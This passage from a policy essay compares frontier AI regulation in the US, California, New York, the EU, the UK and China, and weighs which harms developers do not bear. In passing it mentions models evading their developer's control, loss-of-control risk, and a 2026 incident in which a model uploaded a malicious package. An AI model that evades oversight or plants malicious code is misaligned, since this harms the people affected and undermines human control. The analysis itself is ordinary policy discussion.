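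The accord adds little to what a company would lose if one of these dangers occurred. Within four months, the same government had forced one company's models off the market and asked six companies to supervise themselves. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already called the approach a "shadow AI policy" in June, because officials were intervening case by case without stating any rules.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

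On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that he suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and that the government have authority to block training or releases.

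The proposal targets harms that would fall far more heavily on the public than on developers. For example, a speed limit on AI self-improvement is meant to prevent loss of control. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily, but in a weaker form. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that when a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days, rather than 60 to 90, before using it for research on improving later models. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He offers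 less than he wants the law to require, which is roughly what one would expect if competition limits how much care a single company can take.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that assessments, audits and resident evaluators are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but the many small companies that adapt models for particular businesses cannot.

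Sacks had made a related complaint in October about a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft classified any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier, and Sacks predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

The arithmetic supports him on that point. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁵ operations then costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, the larger run would cost about $35 million after four years. Any fixed compute threshold in a statute will apply to smaller and smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, so a legislature that uses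 one needs to let somebody raise it.

A revenue threshold keeps compliance costs small relative to a company's revenue. If the rules applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual sales, a $20 million compliance bill would never exceed 4% of revenue. But the threshold also exempts small developers, which have the weakest financial reason to be careful because they can lose no more than they are worth. If a start-up worth $50 million had a model that helped cause a $200 billion blackout, it could lose only $50 million, and others would bear almost the whole loss.

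VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models for another reason, because users can download some of them and customise them until few safeguards remain. A sensible compromise would be to require a cheap screening test for any model near the frontier, whoever built it, and impose the expensive duties only on models that turn out to be dangerous. A small firm that adapts a model to sort invoices would never need the test. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is about 1% of revenue even for a start-up with $50 million in sales, and the government could pay instead.

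It is harder to tell whether Amodei's plan amounts to regulatory capture. One warning sign is that large companies support it and it would burden their smaller rivals. A second would be if nobody could name an incident that such a rule might have prevented, but officials can point to the 2026 break-ins. Resident evaluators might well have found the January incident before August. Sacks's objection justifies drafting the threshold carefully, but it is a weak reason to leave the harm unaddressed.

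Congress had not passed any such law by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want heavy regulation but points out that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono hopes this will produce a light-touch law, but it could also produce no law.

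### California and New York

Two states have acted in the meantime. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

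The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), requires both the scale and the conduct, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these kinds of conduct as if any one were enough by itself.

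This combination singles out harms that fall on the public rather than on developers surprisingly well. A fire that caused $10 billion in damage at a developer's own data centre would meet the damage threshold, but it would not normally involve any of the listed conduct. The law also disregards information that people could find in a similar form without a model, so it counts only what AI adds.

At the official US value of $14.2 million per life, $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths, so the two thresholds are reasonably consistent. The $1 billion threshold covers only damage to property, though, and most of the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimated for the CrowdStrike outage was lost business. If a model acting alone caused a similar outage and nobody was hurt, a court might decide that the losses did not count. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up slowly, such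 as one death a week.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later modifications. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that there are about five to eight such companies. Each must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. According to the bill summary on CalMatters, each must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This duty matters because one of the models in Anthropic's break-ins was for internal research.

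New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, originally covered "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Legislators then replaced this definition with California's concept of catastrophic risk (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate uses California's thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage from one incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

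The weakness of both laws is their small penalties. New York's amendment cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in every eight minutes or less at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Neither law sets a minimum level of care like the standard in Shavell's model. A developer mostly has to say what it will do and then do it, so a company guided by its own losses could publish a modest plan and follow it. The laws cover the right harms but do little to change what a developer pays for them. They are still useful because they produce information that a later regulator would need and that a plaintiff might use in court.

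### The European Union's two lists

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, contains two schemes that fit the principle to different degrees. One covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities and reach. This flexibility helps regulators cover small but dangerous developers that a revenue threshold would miss.

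Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, covering harm to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Developers may sign the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to examine four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people.

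The first three match the usual national security list, and the Act's security duty also covers theft of model weights. The manipulation category covers part of the damage to public information, another harm with a large gap. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum for a single violation.

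The other scheme depends on what a system is for. The Act lists eight high-risk areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The scheme applies to a small recruitment agency's software for ranking applicants as well as to products from the largest companies. Providers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, and national authorities supervise them.

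Some of these uses, such as hiring and lending, may well cause large harms that developers don't bear, but a test based on who bears the harm would have produced a different list. A tool that writes insecure code for thousands of businesses may cause heavy losses for people who never used it, yet writing code is not one of the eight areas. Exam-monitoring software is on the list, though its errors usually affect a few students who know they sat the exam and can appeal.

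The European Union had other aims, and its AI Act is a product-safety law that also protects fundamental rights. The list can fairly be criticised as long for a regulator with few staff. Dividing the work partly addresses this, because specialists in Brussels deal with a handful of models while authorities in 27 countries deal with everything else. That works only if the national authorities have enough people who understand the systems.

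In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for the eight areas from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, because technical standards were late. It left the main duties for general-purpose models unchanged. Under the proposal, regulation would apply first to the models with the largest gap between the harm to the public and the share of it that developers bear.

The Act conflicts with the principle by exempting systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which European treaties leave to the member states. It requires a developer to consider whether its model could help a terrorist, but it does not cover an unreliable targeting system that might kill civilians.

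### The United Kingdom: from safety to security

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute's founding paper named four subjects for testing: abilities that could be used for harm as well as good, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The institute also created a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse.

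Most of this change follows the cost gap. Fraud and abusive images have large total gaps, so adding them makes the list better than one limited to attacks on the state. Dropping bias is easier to dispute. Britain's equality commission and data protection regulator can act against discrimination, but neither has the institute's access to unreleased models.

The greater weakness is that the institute has no legal powers, so it tests only what developers choose to show it. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but two and a half years later it has not done so.

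On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, which Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham indicated such principles should come before a British AI bill.

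This order makes some sense. Most of the leading developers are American, so Britain could suffer much of the damage from a model it had no say in releasing. A British law could require a test before a model enters the British market, but it could not stop an attacker abroad from using the same model against a British hospital. Still, Britain could take both steps. A country that already requires tests can point to its own example when it asks other governments to do the same.

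### China's wider net

China regulates far more AI products before release than the United States, and for different reasons. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By the end of 2024, 302 generative services had registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, whereas California's law covers five to eight companies. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

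A technical document from 2024, now the basis of a national standard, shows what officials look for. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state, and the others include discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of privacy. A provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The provider must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

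Some of these harms, including false information, fall on the public rather than on developers. Criticism of the government is not such a harm, because a loss to the rulers is not a loss to the public. The trigger also misses the worst dangers, because the *Interim Measures* exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore use a model with exceptional hacking skills internally without registering it.

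China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, does address loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance, not law. China also has a working system for checking models before release, while the United States has only improvised one. China could add a test for help with bioweapons to that process, which hundreds of providers already know.

### When a nation is too small

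A national regulator that counts only its own residents will undervalue dangers that cross borders. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. In the earlier comparison of programmes, spending $100 million a year on engineered pandemics avoided $250 million of expected harm. If that harm were spread evenly across the world, Americans would receive only about $10 million of the benefit, and a regulator that counted only that share would reject the programme. If every country paid in proportion to its population, the United States would contribute $4 million and gain $10 million.

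Real pandemics do not spread evenly, and a rich country has more output to lose, so the American share could be much larger. The example still shows why every government, acting alone, can regulate a harm too little.

Agreements between countries are slow and expensive, so they too need priorities. Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, propose four factors that give governments reason to cooperate:

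- *Cross-border externalities*: what happens in one country harms or benefits people in others.
- *Regulatory arbitrage*: companies can escape strict rules by moving to a country with lax ones.
- *Uneven governance capacity*: some countries lack the staff or knowledge to regulate well.
- *Interoperability*: rules or technical systems work better if they fit together.

Dennis and colleagues apply these factors to nine policy areas. They find strong benefits from international rules in five: oversight of companies that rent out computing power, records of where content came from, model evaluations, incident monitoring, and risk management procedures. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution, and bias reduction.

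The break-ins of 2026 illustrate the case for monitoring incidents. Programmers in any country could have installed the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded, so a warning from one government would have helped all the others. A developer that one country turns away can rent chips in another, which weakens oversight of computing power. For evaluations, capacity is probably the most important factor, because few countries could test a frontier model by themselves but many could use the results.

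Hiring bias scores lower on the first factor because the employer, the applicant and the court are usually in the same country. Countries also disagree about what counts as unfair. A common rule would bring few benefits and might take years to negotiate.

The four factors measure how much governments would gain from cooperating, but not whether they can. Cooperation is hard when testing whether AI models can help someone make bioweapons. The harm could cross every border, but the tests may require secrets that governments will not share with rivals, and an attacker could use published results to choose a model. Countries could agree that each will test for this ability and report a pass or a failure, while keeping the test questions secret.

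Incident reports are easier to share, and Amodei writes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The disclosure part of Burnham's proposed compact would be another step toward sharing them. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while pursuing cooperation on safety. The two policies can coexist, but China may be less willing to report its accidents to a country that blocks it from buying chips.

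Models with published weights are the strongest case for acting above the national level, because anyone can copy them across a border in minutes and nobody can recall them. They are also hard to regulate nationally. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government little room to regulate them. Even if it did, people could still download foreign models, so an American rule alone would only partly protect Americans.

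### When a state is too small

The same four factors can help divide the work between Washington and the states. California has about 12% of the US population, so a state agency guided only by its own voters would ignore most of the damage from a national blackout. Arbitrage between states is a limited concern, because a state can regulate any model offered to its residents, wherever the company has its offices. New York's original act worked this way. A developer could leave New York's market, but it would lose many customers.

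Capacity matters most in national security. No state has an intelligence service that follows foreign hackers, and most could not afford specialists in biological weapons. Interoperability is another reason to have a single rule for frontier models. If 50 states each required a different safety framework, and each cost $2 million a year to prepare, a developer would spend $100 million a year on paperwork that did little to make the model safer.

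The table applies this reasoning to the main tasks.

| Task | Most suitable level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share warnings about frontier incidents | International | The same flaw can hurt people in many countries |
| Set common methods for testing models | International | Few countries can develop them alone |
| Run secret tests for help with weapons | National | The testers need classified information |
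| Check protection against foreign spies | National | Intelligence agencies know the spies' methods |
| Block or delay a dangerous release | National, with agreement among the leading AI countries | Attackers can switch to a foreign model |
| Protect children who use chatbots | State | Families, schools and courts are local |
| Deal with unfair hiring and lending | State, above a national minimum | Local agencies can hear individual complaints |

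Whether federal officials should take over regulation of frontier AI and forbid the states to act depends on what they would put in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden some state laws, and that the company promised to rewrite the wording after safety advocates objected. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

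A floor protects the public if Congress passes a weak law, because states can add stricter rules, but it risks bringing back the 50 different frameworks. A ceiling saves developers the expense of complying with those frameworks, but if Congress set it too low, no state could correct the mistake. Without a federal statute on catastrophic risk, a ceiling would remove the only binding American rules on the subject without replacing them, leaving the cost gap as wide as if neither state had acted.

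New York's RAISE Act avoids part of this problem. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents. If the federal government creates a good reporting system, a developer could follow the federal rules instead of New York's. Until then, it has to report to New York.
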